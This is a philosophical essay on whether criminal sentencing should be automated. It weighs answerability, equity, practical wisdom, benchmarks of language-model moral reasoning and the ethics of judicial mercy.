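Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that the second defendant does not receive recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. Susienka holds that a correct sentence is not enough to show this respect. Someone has to endorse the sentence for this particular person, aware of what it will do to that person's life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.

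Susienka's complaint rests on existing relationships. A judge has duties to the defendants in the courtroom, much as a doctor has duties to patients. When a system takes over, a particular person stops doing something they owe to another. This complaint would remain even if the system never went wrong, whereas much of the writing on machines and responsibility asks whom to blame when a system does go wrong.

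Part of Susienka's argument is that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a statistical report about others who resemble them in a few respects. A risk score that counts youth against a defendant can fairly be called such a report. But Susienka goes too far in claiming that we learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities. A patient who learns that an illness kills nine people in ten has learned something about their own case. The complaint also doesn't fit a written rule that takes a fifth off an offender's term for certified illness, since that rule uses no data about other offenders.

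Susienka thinks that delegation also harms the people who delegate, because they stop taking responsibility for their society. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to tell a sick defendant that the mandatory minimum is 60 months may decide that the minimum is wrong and say so publicly, but if a system imposes it, nobody in the courtroom has to consider whether to follow the law.

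An opponent can reply that recognition does not justify the additional unjust sentences. At the error rates used earlier, insisting on human judges would mean ten more for every 100 defendants, and those ten people might not feel that they had been given much recognition. Susienka concedes that automated decisions may sometimes be the best option, and would let people choose a machine if, for example, courts had a history of treating people like them unfairly. Susienka's right to a human decision, which would cover only some high-stakes cases, therefore looks like one that defendants could waive.

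### Answerability and reciprocity

A person is answerable for a decision if others can ask them to justify it and they bear responsibility for it. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that a machine cannot be answerable in this way. Tasioulas sets mercy aside and starts from the rule of law, the value that machines seem best placed to serve. The rule of law requires, among other things, that officials' decisions match the law as announced, and Tasioulas thinks it matters how they come to match.

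The model is Plato's comparison of two kinds of doctor in the *Laws*. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries off to the next patient. The free-born doctor looks for the cause of the illness, talks to the patient and the patient's friends, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

A judge should resemble the free-born doctor. Tasioulas argues that the reasons in a judgment must be legal ones and must actually have produced the decision. A program called Lex Machina apparently predicts the results of American patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using features such as the names of the judges and law firms. If a court adopted its predictions as rulings, the rulings might usually agree with the law, but the law would not have produced them. A second program that wrote a legal justification afterwards would not change that.

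Suppose engineers avoid this problem by building a system that applies explicit legal rules. Tasioulas thinks something would still be missing, because the system cannot commit itself to anything. A judge chooses to uphold the law, to apply it faithfully and to take responsibility for the sentence. The defendant also had to choose whether to follow the law. At a trial, each treats the other as someone who responds to reasons, the defendant by arguing and the judge by answering the arguments, which Tasioulas calls reciprocity.

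Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, denies that the process matters in itself. Volokh would accept an AI judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. On this view, a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable only because they tend to produce good results. Tasioulas replies that people who lose a case can value having had a judge who took responsibility, even if they think the judge got it wrong. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders prefer a human judge even when they know that a human might make more errors. That is weak support, because offenders may simply hope to talk a human into a shorter sentence. (Dhami would rather have the algorithm.)

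Another reply is that somebody always answers for a machine, because people designed it and chose to use it. Tasioulas accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of answerability. The designers can explain to any defendant why the system weighs illness as it does, but they never considered this particular defendant. This distinction is convincing for a learned system whose outputs surprise its designers, but less so for a short published rule, where the reasons for the rule and the doctor's certificate may together fully explain the sentence.

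Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that handing moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even if their outputs are accurate, because it turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviour. But Semler also thinks that a system could in principle become a moral agent without being conscious. If that is right, the answerability argument applies to present machines but may not apply to all possible ones. Semler adds that a lack of consciousness would still exclude such an agent from some roles in the moral community.

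### Judges who could stand in the dock

Even a machine that could defend its own reasons could not be sent to prison. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to the same judgement themselves. They say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that a neighbour could one day convict the juror, and can think "there but for the grace of God". Brennan-Marquez and Henderson count this among the best reasons for keeping jury trials, though they don't claim that jury trials began for this reason.

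In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) treat this as a reason for humans to keep making some judgements even if machines become better at them by every utilitarian measure. They also argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, human judges who could never be defendants might be careless about harsh punishments or favour their own class. A machine has no class to favour and gains nothing from carelessness, so it may not need this safeguard.

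This deals with self-interest better than with sympathy, since a machine that will never be ill in a cell has no experience to draw on when sentencing someone who will. But human judges, too, often face the reversal only in theory. A well-paid judge of 60 is unlikely to be sentenced for the kind of crime a 20-year-old commits. A legislature could also restore some reversibility by adopting only systems that would sentence its own members on the same terms.

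### Condemnation in the public's name

Prison differs from a parking fine partly because it carries a stigma. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that punishment expresses a community's disapproval, and *Justice by Algorithm* extends the idea to sentencing. When a judge imposes a term near the maximum because an attacker showed no remorse, the judge is also stating how wrong the attack was. The victim benefits because the sentence shows that the community takes the victim's rights seriously.

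On this view, Judge Joe, who always follows his program, condemns nobody. Taylor says Joe must answer for his decision to rely on the program, but not for each sentence, because the sentences don't express his values. If the program had a racial bias that nobody could have detected in advance, people would learn nothing about Joe from the biased sentences.

Taylor argues that people with the standing to act for the political community must be responsible for every criminal sentence. Taylor calls this "meaningful public control", adapting "meaningful human control", a phrase common in debates about autonomous weapons. A judge need not decide every case, because the responsible people could also be officials who design an algorithm that predictably punishes worse crimes more severely. The private developers of a tool such as COMPAS would qualify only if public bodies closely controlled their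 work. Machine learning makes the condition harder to meet, because the designers may not be responsible for weights that the system learned.

This makes condemnation the easiest of these demands for an automated court to satisfy, since a legislature that enacts a sentencing formula has arguably condemned everyone it covers in advance. But if two people commit the same crime and the sick one gets 48 months instead of 60, the shorter term should mean that the court condemned both crimes equally and then took the illness into account, and the number alone could be read to mean that the sick person's crime was less wrong. Somebody has to make the intended meaning clear, even if it is only a designer who has the system print its steps.

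Condemnation also requires the standing to condemn. Taylor cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby's argument that a state may lack this standing if it is complicit in the crimes it punishes. Automation would do less to silence genuine condemnation in such a state, but Taylor still wants public officials in control so that the hypocrisy is easier to see.

### The encyclical's argument about neutrality

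Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, on 15 May 2026. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). In paragraphs 99 and 102 to 107, *Magnifica Humanitas* argues that delegating decisions to automated systems without a conscience hides exclusion behind apparent neutrality, and that mercy then disappears as a political act.

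Suppose a welfare office stops paying anyone whose fraud score is above 70, and a family receives a letter saying that its score is 74. People chose the threshold and the data, but nobody decided that this family should lose its income. The clerk who answers the phone may feel sorry for them but have no power to make an exception.

Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas* lists the principles of Catholic social doctrine that the encyclical applies: human dignity, the common good, subsidiarity (roughly, leaving decisions at the most local level that can handle them) and solidarity. Catholic teaching grounds human dignity in creation by God and holds that a person hears God's voice in conscience. A secular reader can reject both beliefs and keep most of the argument. The argument needs only three premises: that the system cannot be troubled by what it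 does, that its thresholds reflect somebody's choices, and that only someone with the authority to spare a person can do so.

The use of arrests as a proxy for offending shows that the worry about neutrality is well founded. But people hide exclusion too. The Virginia judges who overlooked high scores more readily for white defendants did not say so, and the scores helped researchers detect the pattern. Whether the worry about mercy is justified depends on how an institution uses its system. If the clerk could restore the family's payments, someone would still be able to show mercy.

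### The case for automated sentencing, and the courts that exist

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues that automated sentencing is permissible in principle. The core of the argument is short:

1. A properly designed system will come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. There is a moral reason to use whatever method comes closest.
3. So, other things being equal, courts should use such a system.

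Thomsen would not train the system on past sentences, because many of them were too harsh. Its designers would write it by hand from a theory of just sentencing. Since theorists disagree, Thomsen suggests weighting each theory's answer by the probability that the theory is true. In one example, three theories recommend 30, 180 and 135 days in prison, and their probabilities are 45, 30 and 25 per cent:

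0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days

According to many theories, punishing too much is worse than punishing too little. A full version would also have to account for this, which could change the figure considerably.

Thomsen considers objections from privacy, transparency and bias, and replies that on each point a well-designed system would do at least as well as human judges. A court can publish a handwritten system in full, for instance, whereas judges' stated reasons are sometimes not their real ones. But none of these objections is about answerability, and the conclusion holds only if other things are equal. Tasioulas and Susienka have given reasons to think they are not. The 101-day sentence illustrates the difficulty. None of the three theories recommends it, so nobody could honestly tell the offender that it is what they deserve. A judge could say only that it is a sensible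 compromise under uncertainty. (That might still be more candid than some sentencing remarks.)

People would still answer for many of the choices in Thomsen's system. Prosecutors would still choose the charge, and a judge would still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances. In the 20-year-old's case, the judge would answer for counting the illness as mitigating, and the designers would answer for how many months it takes off the sentence. Thomsen nevertheless concludes that societies may do better not to try such a system, because "tough on crime" politics would influence the design and judges could no longer soften the results.

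The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argues that critics must compare machines with actual courts, not ideal ones. Many actual courts do badly in that comparison. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases, randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. Figures from a 2019 book put the backlog at 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and people whose cases are never heard get neither recognition nor an answer.

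The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges in their bail data did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In a working paper described in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an algorithm did not make a judge's decisions more accurate, and did worse than the judge when used alone. The study covered only one judge, so it is a poor guide to judges in general.

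Tasioulas replies that human courts can at least aspire to answerability, which gives people something to hope for. That hope is little comfort to someone with a bad judge today, but an appeal court can order a judge who gave no reasons to supply them, whereas no order could make a present-day system take responsibility for its output. Tasioulas accepts that the benefits of machines may sometimes outweigh this loss, and wants people to weigh the two for each proposed use.

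### A judge who always agrees

One compromise is for the machine to recommend and a person to decide. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested whether this makes the procedure seem fair. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. A seminar announcement from NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, describes an online experiment from the project. Each participant assessed a robot court, a human court or a hybrid court in which a judge used algorithmic aids, and the judge's review was either thorough or brief.

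Participants saw the algorithm alone as less fair than a human judge. Giving a human the final say removed this gap, even when the human hardly scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed among white and conservative participants, but only narrowed among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed system seem legitimate. The participants were judging other people's cases, and defendants might be harder to satisfy. Still, if a quick glance reassures the public as much as a careful review does, public acceptance is poor evidence that anyone is answering for the decisions.

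Joe accepts every output of his program, but he still answers for relying on it. He should be able to say why he trusts it, how often it errs and what would make him stop using it. He cannot say why this defendant got 48 months. A judge who thought through every case could explain every sentence even if he always agreed with the program, so constant agreement alone does not disqualify Joe.

The important question is whether the judge would notice a bad recommendation. A court could test this by having judges write down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before they see the algorithm's output. It could also give them practice cases in which the recommendation ignores an obvious illness, and count how many judges object.

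Susienka doubts that reviewers will object often, given the pressure to conform and save time. The legal scholar Karen Yeung, whom Susienka quotes, warns that such people can become "moral crumple zones", there mainly to absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. The bail study adds an awkward complication, because most of the judges' overrides were no better than random ones. A reviewer who takes the job seriously may therefore make the results worse, at least if the judge and the algorithm have the same aim. (The Virginia judges who spared young defendants seem to have had a different one.)

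### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Where a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. A separate directive on criminal justice prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law permits them and guarantees at least a right to human intervention.

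The word "solely" would leave a large loophole if a signature were enough to make a decision count as human. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a judge like Joe would not make a decision human merely by signing it.

The EU AI Act classifies systems that help judges to interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk. Their providers must enable people to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override the output. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in many decisions that significantly affect them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems,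 until December 2027 at the latest for this category. A judge must be able to reject a recommendation, but the Act does not specify how often judges should do so or how long they must spend on a case before agreeing.

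## Practical wisdom and the limits of rules

A judge who is free to reject a recommendation still has to recognise when to do so. That takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis* in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He contrasted it with theoretical knowledge, such as geometry, and with technical skill, such as shipbuilding. Geometry deals with what is always true, but practical wisdom also deals with particular situations, which people learn about through experience. Aristotle thought this was why a young person could be brilliant at mathematics but not yet wise. He also distinguished wisdom from cleverness, which finds the means to any goal, good or bad. A clever judge can find a legal route to almost any sentence but needs wisdom to aim at the right one.

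### Equity and the lead ruler

In *Of equity*, a chapter of the same work, Aristotle argues that lawmakers have to write in general terms even though those terms will sometimes give the wrong result. Equity corrects the law in such cases. The equitable judge makes the decision that the lawmaker would have made if present, and would have written into the law if he had thought of the case. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of each stone.

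Aristotle treats equity as a kind of justice. It can improve on the result of applying the law as worded, but not on justice itself, whereas mercy may spare someone a just sentence. He adds that equitable people tend to take less than their share even when the law is on their side.

Legal philosophers often use the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Suppose an ambulance drives in to help someone who has collapsed. The driver has broken the rule as written. But the council made the rule to keep walkers safe, and it would surely have let the ambulance in if anyone had raised the possibility. An equitable judge would therefore not fine the driver.

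The council could add "except ambulances", but then a crew could drive in to buy ice cream. It could narrow this to "except ambulances answering a call", but a crew answering a call might cut through a crowded children's concert to save 20 seconds. A father driving his choking daughter to the hospital next door would still be breaking the rule. The council might eventually write "except when the emergency justifies the danger". That covers every case, but somebody has to judge whether the danger is justified, which is what the rule was supposed to settle.

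Equity is also risky because judges have to guess what lawmakers would have wanted, and may assume that lawmakers would have agreed with them. If the people who wrote the 60-month guideline were thinking of healthy offenders, a judge who gives the sick 20-year-old 48 months is completing their work, but if they deliberately left illness out, the judge is overruling them.

### McDowell on what a virtuous person knows

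Aristotle's point about the law leaves open whether morality itself consists of rules. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that what a virtuous person knows cannot be written down as a code. He thinks of virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. A kind person notices when someone's feelings call for a response, and gets this right often enough for it to count as knowledge. McDowell rejects the common assumption that this knowledge must consist of principles from which the kind person works out what to do. He argues that however carefully people wrote their principles down, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically would strike even them as wrong. They need not have changed their minds, because the code never fully captured what they thought.

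McDowell argues that it is a prejudice to demand a code before accepting that moral judgement is rational. An opponent may say that without a rule, the kind person's judgements are just a series of reactions. McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, 1004, 1008, sincerely believing that this continues the series in the same way. The pupil could also misunderstand any formula the teacher offers as a correction. So even in arithmetic, people agree on how to continue partly because they share training and a sense of what counts as doing the same thing.

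*Virtue and reason III* (2019), a course handout on the paper, applies this to hard cases, where people who disagree may run out of arguments until one of them can only say, "You just don't see it." If morality worked by deduction from principles, such a case would seem hard only because they weren't clever enough to apply the principles. So deduction may be the wrong model if the case really is hard.

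The example of the pupil suggests that judgement can be rational without a code, but it doesn't establish McDowell's further claim that no moral code could succeed. People can write a good rule for adding 2, and every calculator follows it. The further claim rests mainly on the observation that codes keep running into exceptions. It also depends on McDowell's view that a virtuous person sees what the situation requires overall. If kindness instead supplies only one reason among several, a code might state what kindness favours and leave the weighing to judgement.

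### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that codes run into exceptions because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, a view known as particularism. For example, a good reputation usually supports a shorter sentence, but it may support a longer one if a financial adviser used it to win the trust of the people he robbed.

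A formula that gives reputation a fixed weight will get one of these cases wrong. But a designer can add a second term:

change in months = −6 × *G* + 12 × *G* × *U*

Here *G* is 1 if the offender had a good reputation, *U* is 1 if the offender used it to commit the crime, and each is otherwise 0. An ordinary offender with a good reputation gets 6 months less, and the adviser gets 6 months more. So the fact that the same reason can favour leniency in one case and severity in another rules out fixed weights, but not formulas in general. Dancy's followers would reply that some further fact could reverse the effect again, and that nobody can list all such facts in advance.

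*Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst, 2022) discusses McDowell's related claim that moral requirements "silence" other considerations. To an honest cashier, the pleasure of a holiday paid for with stolen money is no reason at all to steal, so the cashier doesn't weigh it against the wrong of theft. A simple points system would still count that pleasure in favour of stealing.

### Rules with enough exceptions

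Defenders of rules can reply that a long enough list of exceptions can reproduce any finite set of judgements. Suppose three yes-or-no features describe every case, giving 2³ = 8 kinds of case, and a judge has decided whether to reduce the sentence in six of them. A table with six rows reproduces those decisions. The same method works for a million decisions, as long as the judge always treated cases with the same description alike.

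But the table doesn't cover the other two kinds of case. There are four ways to fill in the missing rows, and all four fit the judge's record equally well. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 kinds of case, so even a judge who had decided 10,000 of them would have left more than a million undecided. Nobody can work out how to continue from the table alone, but understanding why the judge decided as he did is often enough. The next case may also depend on something that has no column in the table.

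A defender could go further and say that a judge's brain is a physical system, so some program must match all the judge's decisions, including future ones. That may be true, but a simulation of a brain isn't a code of conduct. McDowell denied that anyone could state principles that other people could apply to find out what virtue requires. His argument is strong against such codes, but it doesn't show that a machine could never match a wise person's judgement.

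### What learning from cases changes

An inductive algorithm might match that judgement without a code. A language model contains billions of numbers that its developers set by training, and none of them is a moral principle, so the argument against codes doesn't apply to it directly. McDowell's account of how people learn to continue a practice sounds a little like training, although he had in mind growing up among other people.

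Cases missing from the training data remain a problem, because many different patterns fit the same data. A model might recommend shorter sentences for sick defendants because illness makes prison harder, or because the phrase "consultant physician" tended to appear in files where the sentence was short. Both patterns give the same results when a consultant writes the medical letter, but they can give different results when a nurse writes it. The model might handle familiar illnesses well but an unprecedented situation badly. It might also propose a sentence when it should have requested information about the treatment the prison offers.

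Weizenbaum argued in 1976 that because nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not yet give them tasks that demand wisdom. This is a claim about the technology of the time, so evidence about newer systems can count against it.

### Who should get the kidney

Developers who want a system to share people's values often ask people to choose between imaginary cases and fit a model to the answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, looked at what such models miss. They interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. Each participant compared three pairs of patients and explained the choices. The descriptions covered six features:

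- years of life the patient would probably gain;
- number of dependants;
- level of obesity;
- weekly working hours after the transplant;
- years on the waiting list;
- past serious crimes.

Many existing models are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Half the participants didn't reason this way. One saw no difference between one dependant and two, reasoning that the suffering of a child who loses a parent is enormous in either case. Suppose for this person a first dependant matters as much as five extra years of life and a second adds nothing. A linear model would have to count each dependant as five years to match the first judgement and as zero to match the second. Other participants counted dependants only if they were young, or cared more about waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

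A programmer can easily write a threshold such as "any dependants or none", so these findings count against simple models more than against formalisation. Keswani and colleagues think that models made of decision rules would do better. But they also think that covering every situation might take too many rules to be practical, and that the rules would have to differ from person to person. A neural network could fit more complicated patterns, but its designers would find it harder to show that it reasons as people do.

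The participants' doubts are harder to model. Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, but decided while comparing two patients that hours might indicate quality of life. A model that assumes fixed preferences would treat this as inconsistency, although the participant had thought of a new reason. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. One made a choice, which is all a survey would have recorded, and then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

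The study is too small to show how common these ways of thinking are, and people's explanations may not match how they decided. Also, not everything a model leaves out is worth keeping. Some participants seem to have ignored certain features partly to make a painful choice easier, and a system that considered those features might have served the patients better.

### Grading the reasoning

A test that checks only verdicts cannot distinguish a model that understands a case from one that is reacting to a phrase in it. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, warn that a model which reaches right answers for the wrong reasons will be unreliable in new situations. Yet Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' ethical competence and found that only 27 graded the quality of the models' reasoning.

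Galatolo and colleagues based their own test on particularism. It uses abstract values such as loyalty instead of fixed rules, and the model has to work out what each value requires in the situation and whether the possible actions comply. The openly available models they tested varied widely in performance and were particularly weak at abductive reasoning, which means inferring the most plausible interpretation rather than deducing a conclusion.

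A larger test, *MoReBench* (2025), has 1,000 moral dilemmas, for which 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning. A language model checks which criteria another model's reasoning meets. To check that the criteria didn't favour one verdict, the researchers asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored about the same. On average, the tested models met 81 per cent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 per cent of those about weighing considerations against one another. (These averages come from the paper's results for each model, and its text gives lower ones.) Models that did well in mathematics or coding were no more likely to do well on this test.

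Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underrates the models. They asked three leading models to write criteria for 100 of the dilemmas, as the experts had done, and the models' lists covered 84 to 89 per cent of the experts' points. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standard, which required only what most good answers would include. After they had models rewrite those criteria, the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

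The higher scores are hard to interpret, partly because models did both the rewriting and the grading. Small models also did nearly as well as large ones. Llama 3.2 3B, tiny by current standards, covered 81 per cent of the experts' points. This suggests that listing relevant considerations requires much less than wisdom. A list can include the defendant's youth, the illness and the seriousness of the crime without helping anyone choose between 48 months and 60. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

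There is some evidence that models' explanations of their moral verdicts may not match the reasoning that led to them. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of research mostly on older models, describes an experiment with 640 versions of the trolley problem. Models appealed more to duties when they reasoned before answering, and more to consequences when they explained their answers afterwards. A court's model might show the same shift when explaining a sentence. None of the 69 papers in the *Beyond Verdicts* survey tested whether models' justifications were the real basis of their verdicts.

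The overview also covers a 2022 test of whether models can identify when a rule should be broken, an ability close to Aristotle's idea of equity. The models relied heavily on the rule's literal meaning and on particular words, and gave too little weight to its purpose. Those models would probably have fined the ambulance driver, but their age makes them weak evidence of what current models would do.

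### Noticing what matters

In the experiments from 2025 by Kilov and colleagues, several models had trouble picking out what mattered from a mass of irrelevant detail. A follow-up gives a better picture of newer models. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. They then repeated the question after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated story or an old chat. To compare the lists, they used a measure of similarity in meaning on which 1 is the maximum. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69. The models were therefore naming much the same features despite the distractions. (Seth Lazar helped write the pessimistic paper of 2025 and both of the optimistic ones of 2026, so this is not a quarrel between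 rival camps.)

The test measures stability, which the researchers describe as necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity. A model that gave the same vague list every time would get a perfect score, and so would one that overlooked the defendant's illness both with and without the distractions. A stable list also doesn't guarantee a stable verdict, because a model might name the same considerations each time but weigh them differently. This could reconcile the test's results with work by Shaw and colleagues, which Zhu and Lazar cite, in which irrelevant emotional text shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent.

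### Knowing when to ask

Only three of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. The 2025 experiments by Kilov and colleagues are somewhat encouraging. On standard dilemmas, raters judged four of the six models better than laypeople at identifying what other information would help. One model still did better than laypeople on the new, noisier cases. But the researchers had asked every model what further information might be relevant. A wise judge asks without being prompted, and also has to decide whether the answer justifies an adjournment.

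Developers can program a system to request help when its confidence falls below some level. This works when the system detects that something is missing, such as a medical report that the file mentions but doesn't include. It fails when the system's confidence stays high because it hasn't detected the gap. Human judges make the same mistake, but a defendant in the courtroom has a chance to interrupt them.

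How far Weizenbaum's claim still holds depends partly on what wisdom includes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the ability to use morally relevant information from a stronger moral competence, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack the stronger kind. Better scores on written dilemmas will not refute Weizenbaum if wisdom requires all of that. But if it requires only good judgement about particular cases, his premise is weaker than it was in 1976, because models can now identify most of the considerations that experts do. A court could reasonably ask a model what the court might have overlooked about the 20-year-old. Letting the model set the sentence would require evidence that it weighs those considerations well in real cases. The follow-up by Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, which used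 only written cases, cautions against assuming that it does.

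## Mercy and its conflict with justice

A wise judge who has weighed everything about the 20-year-old may still conclude that the crime deserves 60 months, but might want to impose 48 out of concern for someone who will be ill in prison. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether that would be a virtue or a lapse.

### Nero's signature and Anselm's puzzle

The Stoic philosopher Seneca, in *Of Clemency*, praised the young emperor Nero for hating to sign a death warrant. Nero's prefect, Burrus, needed him to write down the names of two brigands and the grounds for executing them. Nero had often put it off, and when Burrus finally handed him the document, he exclaimed that he wished he had never learned to write. Seneca had opened the work by offering to be a mirror in which Nero could see himself, and he hoped the good impulse would become a settled policy. (It did not. Nero later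 ordered Seneca to kill himself.)

Seneca gives several definitions of mercy, in case one misses something. He thinks the closest to the truth is that mercy remits part of a punishment that is deserved and due. He anticipates the objection that no virtue gives people less than their due, but replies only that everyone understands mercy as stopping short of a penalty that could justly be imposed.

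Seneca is more definite about what mercy is not. He says its opposite is cruelty, not strictness. He distinguishes it from pity, which is a response to people's misfortunes regardless of their cause, and from pardon, which remits a punishment that ought to be imposed. A wise person therefore never grants pardon, but may mercifully acquit an offender or reduce the penalty when that is the most just course available. Within a few pages, Seneca describes mercy both as punishing less than justice allows and as justice at its best. Later writers have found it hard to hold both views at once, though Seneca dismisses the distinction between mercy and pardon as a dispute about words.

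In the eleventh-century *Proslogium*, Anselm asks how God can justly give everlasting life to someone who deserves eternal death. He answers that punishing the wicked is just because it fits what they deserve, and sparing them is just because it fits God's goodness. He argues that a being who is good to the wicked by sparing as well as by punishing is better than one who only punishes. Anselm admits that this doesn't explain why God saves one of two equally wicked people and condemns the other, which he thinks nobody can comprehend. Defendants would be unlikely to accept such unexplained differences from a judge, though believers may accept them from God.

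### What mercy is, and what resembles it

In criminal punishment, mercy is leniency out of concern for the offender, and only someone with a say in the sentence can show it. Hurd, in *The Morality of Mercy*, treats mercy as lawyers treat crime, as requiring both an act and a state of mind. The act is leniency and the state of mind is a suitable motive, though Hurd cannot find one state of mind that all merciful people share. Most of the philosophical argument is about leniency that gives people less punishment than they deserve, given the harm they did and how far they were to blame.

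Equity, unlike mercy, gives people what they deserve. For centuries, the English law of murder did not distinguish accidental from intentional killing, and the Crown used its "prerogative of mercy" to make the distinction, as Tasioulas (2003) notes in *Mercy*. Despite the name, this was equity, because people who killed by accident did not deserve a murderer's punishment.

An excuse also changes what someone deserves. If a man drives a getaway car because the robbers are holding his daughter, a court that lets him off is recognising that he is less to blame. Hurd thinks much leniency out of pity works the same way, because the judge has decided the offender was too damaged to be fully responsible. By contrast, a merciful judge accepts that the offender is to blame.

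Forgiveness comes from the victim. The American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy defines it as overcoming one's resentment of a wrongdoer for moral reasons. A shopkeeper may forgive the person who robbed him while the state still prosecutes, because the law treats a crime as a wrong against the whole community. Murphy's *Punishment, Forgiveness, and Mercy* (2019) quotes the poet Heinrich Heine's advice that one must forgive one's enemies, but not before they have been hanged. A judge who never resented the robber has nothing to forgive, but can still show mercy.

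A pardon is a legal act that a head of state may perform from mercy or for another reason. Bell (2008), in *Uncompromising Mercy*, gives the example of Gerald Ford, who pardoned Richard Nixon for the good of the nation. Hurd mentions a criminal who won a pardon by agreeing to let a physician cut a hole in his eardrum to study the effect on his hearing.

Other leniency has even less to do with mercy. Bell gives the example of a police officer who lets a speeding driver go because he can't be bothered with the paperwork. The historian Douglas Hay argued that in eighteenth-century England, when nearly every theft was a capital offence, the propertied class used reprieves to keep public anger at a safe level while displaying its power. Tasioulas replies that this strategy could have worked only if people already saw something valuable in mercy.

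### Murphy's dilemma

In 1968 Smart, in *Mercy*, complained that theorists of punishment had said very little about the subject. Much of what philosophers have written since responds to a dilemma that Murphy developed from Anselm's puzzle, notably in *Mercy and Legal Justice* (1986). Applied to a judge, it runs as follows:

1. An offender who receives leniency gets either what they deserve or less than they deserve.
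2. If they get what they deserve, the leniency is justice and not mercy.
3. If they get less than they deserve, the leniency is unjust.
4. A judge ought not to act unjustly.
5. So mercy from a judge is either redundant or wrong.

Murphy supports the second premise by arguing that justice already requires attention to the individual. A just judge ignores an offender's race or ability to pay a bribe, but considers anything that affects what the offender deserves. He argues that only people who think of justice as mechanical rule-following need a separate virtue to explain why judges should look at the details. He also considers whether giving someone less than they deserve could be neither just nor unjust. He replies that standard retributive theories, which base punishment on desert, don't permit this, so under them it is an injustice.

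The dilemma doesn't apply to private creditors. If a neighbour who has lost his job owes someone £500, the lender can cancel the debt without injustice, because the lender has a right to the money but no duty to collect it. A judge has a duty to punish, and any debt the offender owes is owed to someone else. Hurd likewise finds no moral basis for official mercy within a system devoted to giving people what they deserve, but considers mercy essential to love and friendship. The practical worry is that people used to forgiving family and friends may find it hard to stop at work.

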